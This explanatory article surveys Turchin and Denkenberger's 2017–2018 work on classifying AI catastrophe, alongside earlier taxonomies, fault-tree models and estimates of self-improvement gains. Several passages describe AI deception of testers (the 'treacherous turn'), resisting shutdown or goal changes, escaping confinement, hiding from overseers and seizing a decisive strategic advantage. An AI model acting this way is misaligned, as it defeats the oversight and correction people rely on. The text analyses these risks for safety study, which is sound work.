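# Turchin and Denkenberger's classifications of AI catastrophe

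## The authors, their papers and the ideas they started from

In 2017 and 2018 Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks in Moscow, and David Denkenberger, an American engineer, wrote three connected texts in English on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. They use that phrase only for events that lead to human extinction or the end of civilization. One is a manuscript on how an AI might improve itself. Another is a book chapter in which they argue that a self-improving AI would end up seeking military power, whatever its designers built it to do. The third is a journal article that sorts several dozen scenarios by how far AI has developed and by whose action or failure causes the catastrophe.

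### The two authors

Of the three texts' authors, only Turchin is Russian. He was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and joined the Russian transhumanist movement in 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*, a profile for one of its conference speakers. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.) He has worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow since 2010, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*. He also founded Digital Immortality Now, a startup that planned to gather DNA samples, video logs and art about personal memories so that a future superintelligent AI could reconstruct the person. Gizmodo's *Digital Immortality Now Will Help You Prepare for AI Jesus* pointed out that no such AI exists. Turchin therefore both fears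 superintelligence and hopes for a great deal from it, which may help explain why the three texts give so much space to well-meaning AIs that go wrong.

Denkenberger came to AI from disaster preparedness. His homepage lists degrees from Pennsylvania State University (2002), Princeton (2005) and the University of Colorado at Boulder (2010), the last a doctorate in civil engineering with a dissertation on a heat exchanger that he patented. He co-founded and directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on how to feed people if a nuclear war or a similar shock cripples agriculture, and he co-wrote a book on the subject, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. This is still his main work. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports sixteen research papers for the year, and the topics it highlights include seaweed cultivation and the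 vulnerability of urban water supplies.

When the AI texts came out, Denkenberger taught architectural engineering at Tennessee State University and was an associate of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. He later moved to the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF), and is now an associate professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. He is still an affiliate of UAF, and its *David Denkenberger* lists his expertise as heat exchangers, micro-nuclear reactors and the organic Rankine cycle (a way of generating power from low-grade heat).

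Turchin and Denkenberger shared an interest in comparing ways the world could end. Neither trained as a computer scientist, and for these texts they worked from published arguments, historical analogies and rough estimates, not experiments on AI systems. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a six-colour scale for these dangers, modelled on the one astronomers use for asteroids. They rated AI red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology a step lower at orange, and asteroids green.

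The work's Eastern European influences appear mostly in its examples. The references for the journal article include novels by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky and by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, and the chapter uses Soviet history as a cautionary tale. The theory is Anglo-American and comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was then at Oxford. Turchin knew both men's work closely. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he had translated Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a factor in global risk and Bostrom's "Existential Risks" into Russian.

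### Three texts and how they depend on one another

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) dated their manuscript, *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, March 2018, but they cite it elsewhere as a work of 2017, so some version already existed by then. PhilArchive, an open repository for philosophy papers, holds two versions with the same date and abstract. Version 1 names both men on its title page, while version 2 names only Turchin (2018). They cite the manuscript as joint work in the chapter and the article. A reworked draft, *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, later appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong for comments. It gave a much bolder estimate of how far self-improvement could go. No journal appears to have published any of these versions.

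The chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* appeared in 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a CRC Press volume edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Turchin and Denkenberger credit Yampolskiy with suggesting the topic. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger 2018) brought the earlier material into one table. This article came out in the journal *AI & Society*, online on 3 May 2018 and in print in 2020.

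The citations run mostly in one direction, from the chapter and the article to the manuscript. In the chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger cite the manuscript repeatedly on the speed of self-improvement, the danger that an AI stops working while it changes itself, and the possible conflict between an AI and its improved successor. They list the article as under review. In the article, they cite the chapter as a CRC Press publication and rely on the manuscript twice, once for the claim that an AI under competition will choose riskier ways to improve itself, and once for a distinction between gradual and radical self-modification. The manuscript does not cite either work in the same way, though the LessWrong draft refers readers to a joint 2017 text on regulating an AI arms race.

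So both published works rely on a draft that no journal seems to have reviewed. This matters most for the authors' claim in the chapter that a single AI will outrun everyone else only under certain assumptions about how fast AIs improve, how far apart the research teams are and how advanced the surrounding AI already is. They cite only their own draft for these conditions.

### The picture they inherited

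Turchin and Denkenberger's baseline is the same scenario they were questioning there. As they summarize it in the article, Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect AI to grow in power steadily until one system crosses a threshold and can improve itself. That system then surpasses all others by many orders of magnitude and becomes a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker with effective control over the whole world. A world government strong enough to suppress every rival would also be a singleton, and an AI could become one with a large state as its partner.

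At the start of the manuscript, Turchin and Denkenberger discuss Yudkowsky's analogy between the threshold and a nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, *k* further atoms, so one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round. A small difference in *k* around 1 decides whether the reaction explodes or dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round has about 117 fissions, but if *k* is 0.9, the reaction has almost stopped by then. On the analogy, an AI below the threshold makes improvements to itself that lead to ever smaller ones, while above it each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The same passage also includes the claim that an AI past the threshold changes too quickly for its creators to correct its goals. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that something like this could happen but think the physics analogy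 is misleading, and much of the manuscript explains why.

Several terms go with this picture, and the authors use them throughout.

"Takeoff" is the period in which an AI rises from about human level to far above it. A takeoff is "hard" if it lasts days to months and "soft" if it lasts years. The speed matters because it affects how much of an advantage a head start gives. If two AIs follow the same path four weeks apart, the leader is sixteen times as capable as the follower when capability doubles every week, but less than 3 per cent more capable when it doubles every two years.

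Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has cooperated with its creators begins to act against them. For example, a system might pass every safety test because it has worked out that developers retrain systems that fail, so its good behaviour during testing would not be evidence of good goals. Once copies of it were running on machines the developers could not reach, it would stop cooperating because it no longer had a reason to.

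A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. An AI that could disable every nuclear arsenal before any government could respond would have one. In the standard picture, an AI gains this advantage through a hard takeoff, although the researcher Kaj Sotala had already described ways an AI might gain it without improving itself.

Turchin and Denkenberger take their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and make no forecast of their own. The respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061, and around a tenth of them expected human-level AI as early as 2023.

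Their main addition to the baseline is "young AI", a stage between today's specialized systems and an all-powerful singleton. A young AI is slightly above human level and already improving itself, but still weak enough that humans or rival systems could destroy it. In the standard picture this stage is so short that hardly anyone had looked at what might happen during it. In the chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger say this is why other writers had neglected the military side of an AI takeover, since a first superintelligence immeasurably stronger than everyone else has no need of a war. That explanation is plausible, and their own argument also depends heavily on a takeoff slow enough for opponents to matter.

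### Goals that almost any AI would share

The standard picture also needs a reason why an AI would seek power when nobody had asked it to. The usual answer goes back to "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs with quite different final goals would behave alike, because some intermediate goals help achieve nearly any final goal. Self-preservation and gaining resources are two of these "drives". The word means that the system will act as if it had these goals, even if no programmer wrote them in, and does not imply that the machine feels anything.

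Bostrom later listed five such convergent goals, and Turchin and Denkenberger adopt his list in the chapter. A deliberately harmless example can illustrate these goals: an AI whose only goal is to catalogue every species of beetle.

- **Self-preservation.** If someone switches the AI off, the catalogue stays unfinished, so the AI has a reason to prevent this.
- **Goal-content integrity**, or keeping its goals from changing. A later version of the AI that cared about ferns would neglect the beetles, so the present version has a reason to resist any edit to its goals.
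- **Cognitive enhancement.** A cleverer AI would tell similar species apart more reliably.
- **Technological perfection**, meaning the search for better technical solutions. Better drones would reach insects in the forest canopy.
- **Resource acquisition.** More computers, money and vehicles would all speed up the work.

The argument is meant to apply to goals that have nothing to do with beetles. But an AI that has a reason to seize resources won't necessarily do so. If its goal is modest or time-limited, it might find that the drawbacks outweigh the gain. The chapter allows for this by limiting its claim to AIs that aim at their own long-term existence or have unbounded goals that span the whole Earth.

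The whole baseline depends on the goal of cognitive enhancement, which is supposed to make an AI cross the threshold on its own. The reasoning is that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater capability serves essentially any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, restates this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* in order to dispute it. Turchin and Denkenberger do not go that far. They keep Bostrom's five goals and propose another, a drive to acquire the means of defeating or coercing rivals without negotiation.

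### The complaint about two poles

Turchin and Denkenberger objected to how narrow the discussion of these ideas was. They write in the article that public debate "tends to cluster around two poles". These are unemployment, as machines take over people's jobs, and the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent AI that pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, so single-mindedly that it uses up the planet, including people, as raw material. Unemployment is too mild to count as a catastrophe under their definition, and they set it aside at the outset, although it appears again in one cell of their table. The paperclip maximizer does count, but it belongs to one late stage of one scenario.

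They thought this left out dangers both before and after the takeover. Computer viruses equipped with specialized AI could do enormous damage before any machine improves itself. Long after a takeover, an AI that runs the world could stop working, and everything that depended on it would stop too. They use "orphaned" for some risks that were once described in print but are no longer discussed, because they went out of fashion or rival groups of researchers fell out. They worried most about the early dangers, since these are nearer in time and work on giving a superintelligence the right goals would not prevent them.

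In the chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar complaint about two other camps, the people who study autonomous weapons and those who study superintelligence. They hoped that the idea of an AI arming itself might connect the two.

The charge sounds about right as a description of newspaper coverage in 2017, though Turchin and Denkenberger support it with no count of articles or survey of opinion. It is less convincing about specialists. In the article's conclusion, they extend the charge from public debate to the two "main points of view" on AI risk, but in the introduction they cite a series of researchers, including Yampolskiy and Sotala, who had already listed or classified dangers well away from both poles.

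## How AI risks were classified before 2018

The earliest scheme that Turchin and Denkenberger cite began as a joke. Yudkowsky (2003) posted a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" for a tabletop role-playing game to an email discussion list, in a message titled *HUMOR*. "Friendly AI" was his name for an AI that reliably benefits people. A player whose attempt to build one fails badly rolls three ten-sided dice and looks up the total to find out what happens to the world. On an 18, the AI faithfully carries out any request that a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves. On a 20, it works as intended for an hour and then goes silent.

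The table has no categories, and an outcome's number doesn't indicate its cause or timing. But the dice give each outcome a probability, which the serious schemes did not. Middling totals come up most often, and the two most likely outcomes, at 7.5 per cent each, are that the AI explodes and injures anyone within thirty metres, and that it announces that its tiny machines will soon permeate the Earth, after which nothing happens. The joke had a serious point, since the game's rules, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Humor*, rate the skill of building AI as "Hard", a "seed AI" (one able to start improving itself) as "Very Hard" and a friendly AI as "Ridiculously Hard".

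### Sorting the remedies

Just over a decade later, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, sorted the proposed remedies. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. Their survey, which first appeared online in December 2014, has three groups of proposals:

- **Societal proposals** range from doing nothing, through regulating research, to giving it up altogether.
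- **External constraints** limit what an AGI can do from outside, for example by confining it.
- **Internal constraints** are part of the AGI's design. An "Oracle AI" that only answers questions belongs here, and so does a system that learns human values.

A scenario's place in this scheme depends on the remedies that might stop it. In one of Sotala and Yampolskiy's scenarios, a takeoff stays soft for ten years, giving everyone a false sense of security, until a hardware breakthrough makes it hard. People could correct the machines' ethics gradually during the soft takeoff but would have no time to do so afterwards, so Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted a combination of remedies that would work at either speed.

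They also explained why the acceleration might come as a surprise. If people do half the work of developing AI and the automated half takes almost no time, halving the human share at most doubles the speed. Cutting it from 50 per cent to 1 per cent makes development about fifty times faster. (They give the figure as ninety-nine, which seems to be a slip.)

Turchin and Denkenberger describe Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as a "full taxonomy" of ways to align AI with human values. This overstates its coverage, since Sotala and Yampolskiy call the proposals they review "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". They also set a much lower bar for catastrophe than Turchin and Denkenberger do, at ten million deaths. The survey is most useful for comparing remedies. Sotala and Yampolskiy favour regulation and confinement, among other remedies, for the medium term, and put more hope in value learning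 and human-like designs for the long term.

### Sorting by cause

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified the ways an AI can become dangerous by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause. Three of the causes are external: deliberate acts, mistakes and the system's environment. The fourth, the AI's modification of itself, is internal. The table below gives one of his examples for each of the eight combinations of timing and cause.

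| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | The AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An insider sabotages the code | Designers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | Researchers extract an AI from an alien signal | A self-improving AI starts to pursue goals of its own |
| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses a sign in the code, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximize it | The AI misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the AI friendly | The AI passes every test for years, then turns on people |

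Yampolskiy thought the first column mattered most. Someone who sets out to build a harmful AI can deliberately include every other kind of fault in it, so he concluded that malicious design is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. This is a good argument that malicious design is the worst case, but not that it is the most likely one. He doesn't estimate how often people would try it compared with how often they would make mistakes.

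Yampolskiy acknowledged that most of the problems he lists could go in more than one cell of his matrix, and that the line between before and after deployment becomes "very blurry" for an AI that keeps changing itself. For such systems, he suggested, it might make more sense to divide the dangers into those before and after the AI exceeds human intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger later applied much the same idea to the whole field, and describe his matrix as similar to theirs but with "lower resolution". The matrix's simplicity has helped it last, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), which includes a large database of AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification by cause.

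### What a fault tree can calculate

Engineers use fault trees to show which things have to go wrong together, which a matrix of causes doesn't show. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough.

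Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to AI in a paper that a journal published in 2017. Both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Near the top of their tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
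4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum divide some of these further. The AI's goals can be unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because the programmers implement it badly, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. An AI that hoards the world's resources to play better chess is an example of wrong theory. Its programmers may have made no coding errors, but they gave it a goal that turned out to be unsafe. The model also includes protective measures, such as review boards for risky research, with arrows pointing to the faults they might prevent.

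They left out probabilities because the uncertainties were so large. The small tree below borrows a few of their conditions to show what the method could do with numbers. **All the probabilities are invented.**

```
CATASTROPHE  [AND: all three must happen]
|
+-- Someone builds a self-improving AI             0.5
|
+-- Its goals are unsafe  [OR: one is enough]
|     +-- Designers choose the wrong goal          0.2
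|     +-- A coding error distorts the goal         0.1
|
+-- Containment fails  [AND: both must happen]
      +-- Limits on self-improvement fail          0.5
      +-- The AI escapes its confinement           0.4
```

Suppose first that the events are independent. The chance that neither fault affects the goals is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance of unsafe goals is 0.28. Containment fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

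The tree also lets an analyst compare remedies. Eliminating coding errors would lower the risk to 2 per cent, but halving the chance of escape would lower it to 1.4 per cent. A list that included both "coding error" and "escape" would give no reason to prefer one remedy to the other. An analyst can also identify the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the accident. Both of this tree's minimal cut sets include the escape and the failed limits on self-improvement, so a perfect safeguard against either would block every route. A perfect way of choosing goals would still leave the route through a coding error.

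The results depend heavily on the gates. If either containment failure were enough by itself, containment would fail with probability 0.7, and the risk of catastrophe would rise to 9.8 per cent. Barrett and Baum's preprint joins the two failures with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next, but only "and" fits their definition of containment, since the AI gains no decisive advantage if either barrier holds. They labelled another gate "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether safety measures taken before takeoff could replace those taken during it, or whether both were necessary.

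Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an AI clever enough to get round the limits on its self-improvement would probably be good at escaping too. If its chance of escape in that case were 0.9, the diagram would have the same boxes, but the risk would be 6.3 per cent, more than twice the original figure.

A fault tree's accuracy depends on its structure and numbers, and for AI catastrophe both are still mostly guesswork. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is still hard to use for prioritizing mitigations or deciding how much risk to accept. Barrett and Baum's tree also covers only one kind of disaster, in which an AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and takes control, so it omits others, such as one caused by a computer virus equipped with narrow AI.

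### Catastrophe without a hard takeoff

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) questioned whether an AI had to be much more intelligent than people. He argued that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage but isn't necessary. The AI may need only one offensive ability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself. In his example, an AI with only moderate skill in production and logistics devastates society with a single type of attack, then builds the infrastructure it needs with factories it bought legally. To explain why a small edge might be enough, he borrowed the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker only has to succeed once.

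On this account, how capable an AI must be depends on its goals. An AI that only calculates the digits of pi could accept the end of civilization if it could keep its computers running afterwards. One that cared about the people now alive would need a less destructive plan, which might take more skill. Needing electricity and spare parts should make both cautious. But Sotala noted that an AI that expects people to destroy it might attack before it knows whether it can rebuild. Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI would be in this position.

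AIs could gain control without an attack. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) listed four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, including one in which people gradually hand over control because automation is profitable. These routes can combine, since an AI that had gradually gained a good deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. In 2017 Sotala considered collective takeoffs, in which many AIs become more powerful together. His earlier survey with Yampolskiy had described one version, from the writer J. Storrs Hall, in which AIs that trade with one another improve as a community and outpace humans.

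"Disjunctive" here means that any one of the routes would be enough to cause disaster. Showing that a hard takeoff is impossible therefore rules out only one of them. One objection is that a long list of routes can make disaster sound likely even if every route is very improbable. Sotala's posts don't assign probabilities to the routes, so they don't settle how likely disaster is.

Sotala later extended the argument to disasters short of a takeover. His post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI with such an advantage might kill hundreds of millions of people without being able to rule the survivors. The post summarizes a chapter in which Sotala discusses dangerous capabilities that could emerge anywhere between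 narrow AI and superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger cite his posts from 2016 and 2017 but not this chapter, which makes a point similar to one of theirs.

### Turchin's map

Turchin had been sorting failures by stage since 2015. His *A Map* (2015), a diagram with a commentary on LessWrong, grew out of a presentation he gave in Russian at a Moscow meetup of the forum's readers that June. He later said that he had converted it into the 2018 article. In both works, AI can fail before it begins to improve itself, during takeoff while it is breaking out of confinement, or after it has taken over the world, when its goals turn out to be hostile or subtly flawed. It can also halt at a late stage for technical or "philosophical" reasons. The article's abstract repeats much of the map's introduction almost word for word.

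Turchin wrote that most of the ideas came from Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit. He took from Goertzel the argument that if an AI acquires bad goals before it begins to improve itself, there should be a short period when it is dangerous but can't yet hide its goals well, and people could catch it then. But Turchin thought testers might see nothing wrong with an AI's goal while it was still weak, because many goals look harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful, but an AI that sets out to make 10³⁰ of them threatens everyone's existence.

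The idea of halting came from the Russian blog. As an AI gets better at optimizing, it can finish any task in a finite time, and then it stops. Turchin himself raised the obvious objection that many goals have no end, but replied that a sufficiently clever AI might find a way to regard even such a goal as complete. For instance, a paperclip maximizer that came to believe everything possible already exists might conclude that nothing it did could change the number of paperclips. He admitted that the example was simplistic and that someone could refute it.

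The map influenced the Western schemes. Yampolskiy cited it in his taxonomy later that year for several dangers, including AIs going to war with each other and an AI killing people to simplify its model of the world. He also thanked Turchin, Baum and Barrett for comments on his draft. The people classifying AI risks at the time were a small group who read one another's work, so similarities between their schemes are weak evidence that they reached the same conclusions independently.

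Turchin's priorities changed between the map and the article. In 2015 he called failures before self-improvement "unlikely", but by 2018 he and Denkenberger considered the neglect of early risks especially worrying. He also wrote in 2015 that an AI that halted would pose no existential risk if it had arranged for its goals to continue and those goals were sound. A reader objected that even a friendly AI could cause a disaster by halting if it controlled all the world's robots. In the article, Turchin and Denkenberger treat such a halt as a danger in its own right.

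Most of the other schemes did not follow risks through successive stages of AI power. A programming error could stop an AI that runs a power grid, and a similar error could stop one that runs the whole world. Both errors belong in the same cell of Yampolskiy's matrix, by mistake and after deployment. Yet engineers could restart the grid, while if the AI running the world stopped, there might be nobody left who knew how to run anything without it. Turchin's map separates the two cases by stage, but stages alone don't show whose error it was or who could have prevented it, so the 2018 table added a second dimension to show this.

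## How an AI could improve itself, level by level

How dangerous an AI becomes depends partly on which parts of itself it can change. In their manuscript, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a self-improving AI as a stack of levels, with its hardware at the bottom and its final goal at the top. They ask what the AI could gain and what might go wrong at each level.

Turchin and Denkenberger offer this stack in place of Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons are physical things, and more of them directly cause more fissions. Intelligence, in the definition they take from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is a measure of how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, and a measure can't cause its own increase. An AI has to find something specific to change and then check that the change helped, and the checking may slow it down considerably.

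### Four kinds of improvement

The manuscript defines four terms, all relative to some goal. An agent *improves* when it becomes better at consistently reaching that goal, whoever makes the change. It *self-improves* when it changes itself to reach the goal better. *Recursive* self-improvement is a series of such changes in which the results of earlier changes help produce later ones. *Meta-improvement*, a special case of recursion, is an increase in the agent's ability to improve itself.

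Engineers improve a flood-forecasting AI when they connect it to more river gauges. If the AI rewrites its own model of melting snow, it improves itself. If it writes a faster simulator and then uses the simulator to find a better snow model, the self-improvement is recursive. If it works out which kinds of changes to its code tend to succeed, it has become better at improving itself. An AI could also gain a lot from separate changes that never build on one another, and the manuscript's main argument depends on that possibility.

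To start improving itself on its own, an AI needs a model of itself, access to its own code, the skill to rewrite that code, and a reason to do so. Turchin and Denkenberger think the reason is the hardest part to predict, because even a harmless goal can lead an AI to improve itself. An AI might conclude that it has to become more capable because its goal is open-ended, such as "improve human conditions", because it must be completely certain of success, or because it expects someone to switch it off before it finishes.

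An AI may not need general intelligence to improve itself. The manuscript gives the example of Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, which worked with rules of thumb and could also revise them. Such a system could be especially dangerous, since it might become very good at writing code without understanding what people are or what they want.

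### From chips to organizations

The table below gives Turchin and Denkenberger's guesses at how much each level could multiply a young AI's "optimization power". The last row is an exception, because they place its gain at the narrow AI stage.

| Level | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| **Hardware** | 3 from faster processors; 100 from specialized chips; 1,000 to millions from more computers |
| **Learning** | Millions from training; millions from simulations and other active learning; thousands from important new facts |
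| **Code** | 2 from debugging; 10 from new subprograms; 100 from rewriting the core; 10 from "meta-meta" changes |
| **Goal system** | 1,000 from changing intermediate goals |
| **Outside resources** | 1,000 |
| **Number of AIs** | 1,000 |
| **The human team** | 1,000 |

Hardware is the simplest place to start. In the manuscript, the authors allow for a gain of two to five times from faster processors in the early stages, since chips are already close to their physical and economic limits. More computers might give a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more, depending on how small the AI was at first. Specialized chips might also give a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the AI would need money, access to a factory and at least a month. A large order of chips could also expose an AI that was trying to stay hidden, so the authors recommend keeping chip factories and their orders firmly under human control.

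Turchin and Denkenberger rely most on learning, although most writers don't count it as self-improvement because ordinary narrow AI can do it. Their best example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed the best humans after several hours of training, without recursion. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while an AI learning chemistry or politics would often have to wait for real-world results. They acknowledge that real experiments are slow because some natural processes have fixed speeds.

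The amount an AI learns is also a poor predictor of how much the learning helps. Reading millions of books might change little, while learning one password could let an AI out of the computer that confines it. New methods of thinking can have a similarly large effect, and Turchin and Denkenberger consider them the most promising way for a "boxed" AI, one that its developers have cut off from the outside world, to improve itself. Such an AI couldn't buy hardware or easily copy itself, and might be unable to edit its code, but it could still write better rules for its own reasoning, as Eurisko did. They estimate that learning and such rules could make a boxed AI 10 to 1,000 times more capable, perhaps enough for it to escape.

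The manuscript describes limited gains from rewriting code, which is what most people imagine when they hear of self-improving AI. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, can optimize their own code, but the gain levels off at around 20 per cent. Writing small new programs for new tasks is safer and more useful. Larger gains would require changing the AI's core, which runs its "master algorithm", the main principle by which it thinks. An example would be replacing a neural network with a system that reasons by explicit probabilities.

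An AI could also try to improve the way it improves itself, and then improve that process in turn. The authors expect a sensible AI to stop after a few of these meta-levels, because each is more abstract than the last and yields less. They take as a warning the Soviet school of "methodology" around the Moscow philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky. As they describe it, its members tried to create a new method of thinking by applying their method to itself, and produced an enormous amount of text with very few practical results. The authors admit that their reading is simplified, and a single handbook chapter is weak evidence for such a harsh judgment. The school may also be a poor model for an AI, which could test each new method on problems with known answers and drop the ones that didn't help.

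Most of the changes at the level of goals are ways an AI could fail. It might hack its reward signal and stop doing anything useful. It might keep the wording of its goal but change the interpretation, as when a robot told to remove all the spheres from a room decides that its owner's head is a sphere. Or its goal might drift slightly when it moves to a new design, and the new version would have no reason to correct the error because it wouldn't be an error by the new version's standards. The manuscript's definition of improvement holds the goal fixed, so none of these changes qualify. The manuscript also doesn't explain its factor of 1,000 for changing intermediate goals.

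An AI could also gain power without becoming more intelligent. It could earn money, find allies, hire a programmer or offer a bounty for the best version of a module. It could run copies of itself and organize them into something like a research institute, although extra copies would bring diminishing returns and might fight one another.

Finally, the self-improving system could be a whole company, including its staff and software. Google was the manuscript's main example. The company's neural networks could already design other neural networks, and it built its own chips to run them, though people still did many of the steps. Better products brought customers, whose data trained better products. The speed of human thinking limits such a loop. But Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI that works with its makers may outperform one that rebels, because it doesn't have to put effort into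 escaping and hiding.

The American engineer Eric Drexler made a much fuller case for this kind of improvement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI development could become recursive as people automated more of its tasks, without any single agent rewriting itself or pursuing its own goals. If he is right, many of the dangers that the manuscript attributes to a self-modifying agent are avoidable, because the work of improvement can be divided among tools, though someone would still have to test the results.

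### The arithmetic of thirty small gains

The manuscript's central claim is that an AI could become mildly superintelligent without recursion. Returns diminish on each level, but gains on different levels multiply.

Chess provides the evidence that one kind of improvement has diminishing returns and that gains from different kinds multiply. The number of moves a program can look ahead grows with the logarithm of the number of positions it examines, so it must examine about three times as many to see one move further. Adding processors helps less and less, and playing strength rises even more slowly. But in a study of parallel search that Turchin and Denkenberger cite, the combined effect of adding processors and making them faster was the product of the two separate effects. This is reasonable support for multiplying two kinds of hardware gain in one kind of program, but they extend it to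 many other improvements, from debugging to making allies.

Their estimate follows in one line. There are around 30 sublevels, and if each only doubles the AI's power, the total gain is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. An AI that began at the level of one person would then match a billion people, and since most people don't do science, they reckon it would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity. They call this estimate conservative. Their guesses for the separate levels give a far larger total, which they put at around 10³³ and say "can't be taken as a meaningful prediction". (The figures for young AI in fact multiply to about 6 × 10³³, even with the lowest value for extra computers.)

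The "conservative" figure is also very sensitive to its assumptions. The next table shows the total gain for different sizes of improvement and numbers of independent sublevels.

| Gain on each sublevel | 10 independent sublevels | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2 times** | 6 | 38 | 237 |
| **1.5 times** | 58 | 3,325 | about 192,000 |
| **2 times** | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.07 billion |

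The manuscript reports a gain of 1.2 times for compilers that optimize themselves. If every sublevel produced only that gain, the AI would end up about 240 times as capable. The headline figure is roughly four and a half million times larger.

Whether the gains are independent matters as much as their size. Gains that speed up the same step multiply, but they speed up the whole project less if other steps take as long as before. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 50 spent on computing and 50 on waiting for an experiment. Chips that are twice as fast reduce the total to 75 hours, and code that needs half as many operations reduces it to 62.5. The computing now runs four times as fast, but the whole project runs only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant computing could only double its speed.

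Some of the sublevels also overlap. Money is useful largely because it buys computers, and copies need computers to run on, so counting the three as separate doublings partly counts the same gain three times. Other sublevels, such as reward hacking, aren't gains. Many of the sublevels also aren't available at the same time; for example, an AI can't order chips while it is boxed.

It is also doubtful that a billionfold gain would make an AI equivalent to a billion people, since that much raw effort would not necessarily achieve what a billion well-organized people could. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves observe that the effectiveness of a scientific institute grows more slowly than its staff.

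So the estimate isn't very reliable, but a weaker form of the claim still holds. An AI that became 237 times as capable would be well within the range of 10 to 1,000 times that Turchin and Denkenberger think might be enough for a boxed AI to escape. It also wouldn't need to beat people at everything. They point out that diminishing returns in ability don't imply diminishing returns in success, because an AI may only have to cross the threshold at which it wins.

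### How would it know that it had improved?

An AI that changes itself needs a way to tell whether the new version is better, and a single score can hide important differences. In one of the manuscript's examples, one AI completes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100, while another completes nine of difficulty 110 and fails badly on the tenth. Their average scores are almost the same (100 and 99). The first is better for driving a car, but the second may be better for research. An AI can improve by raising its typical performance, reducing rare failures or applying a skill in a new field, and a change that helps in one of these ways may hurt in another.

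An AI can measure its progress on problems that people have already solved, but measurement becomes harder once it has surpassed them, because it then has no known answers to check against and no human opponents of its own strength. It could compete against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did, but Turchin and Denkenberger worry that two powerful enough copies might carry the contest into the outside world.

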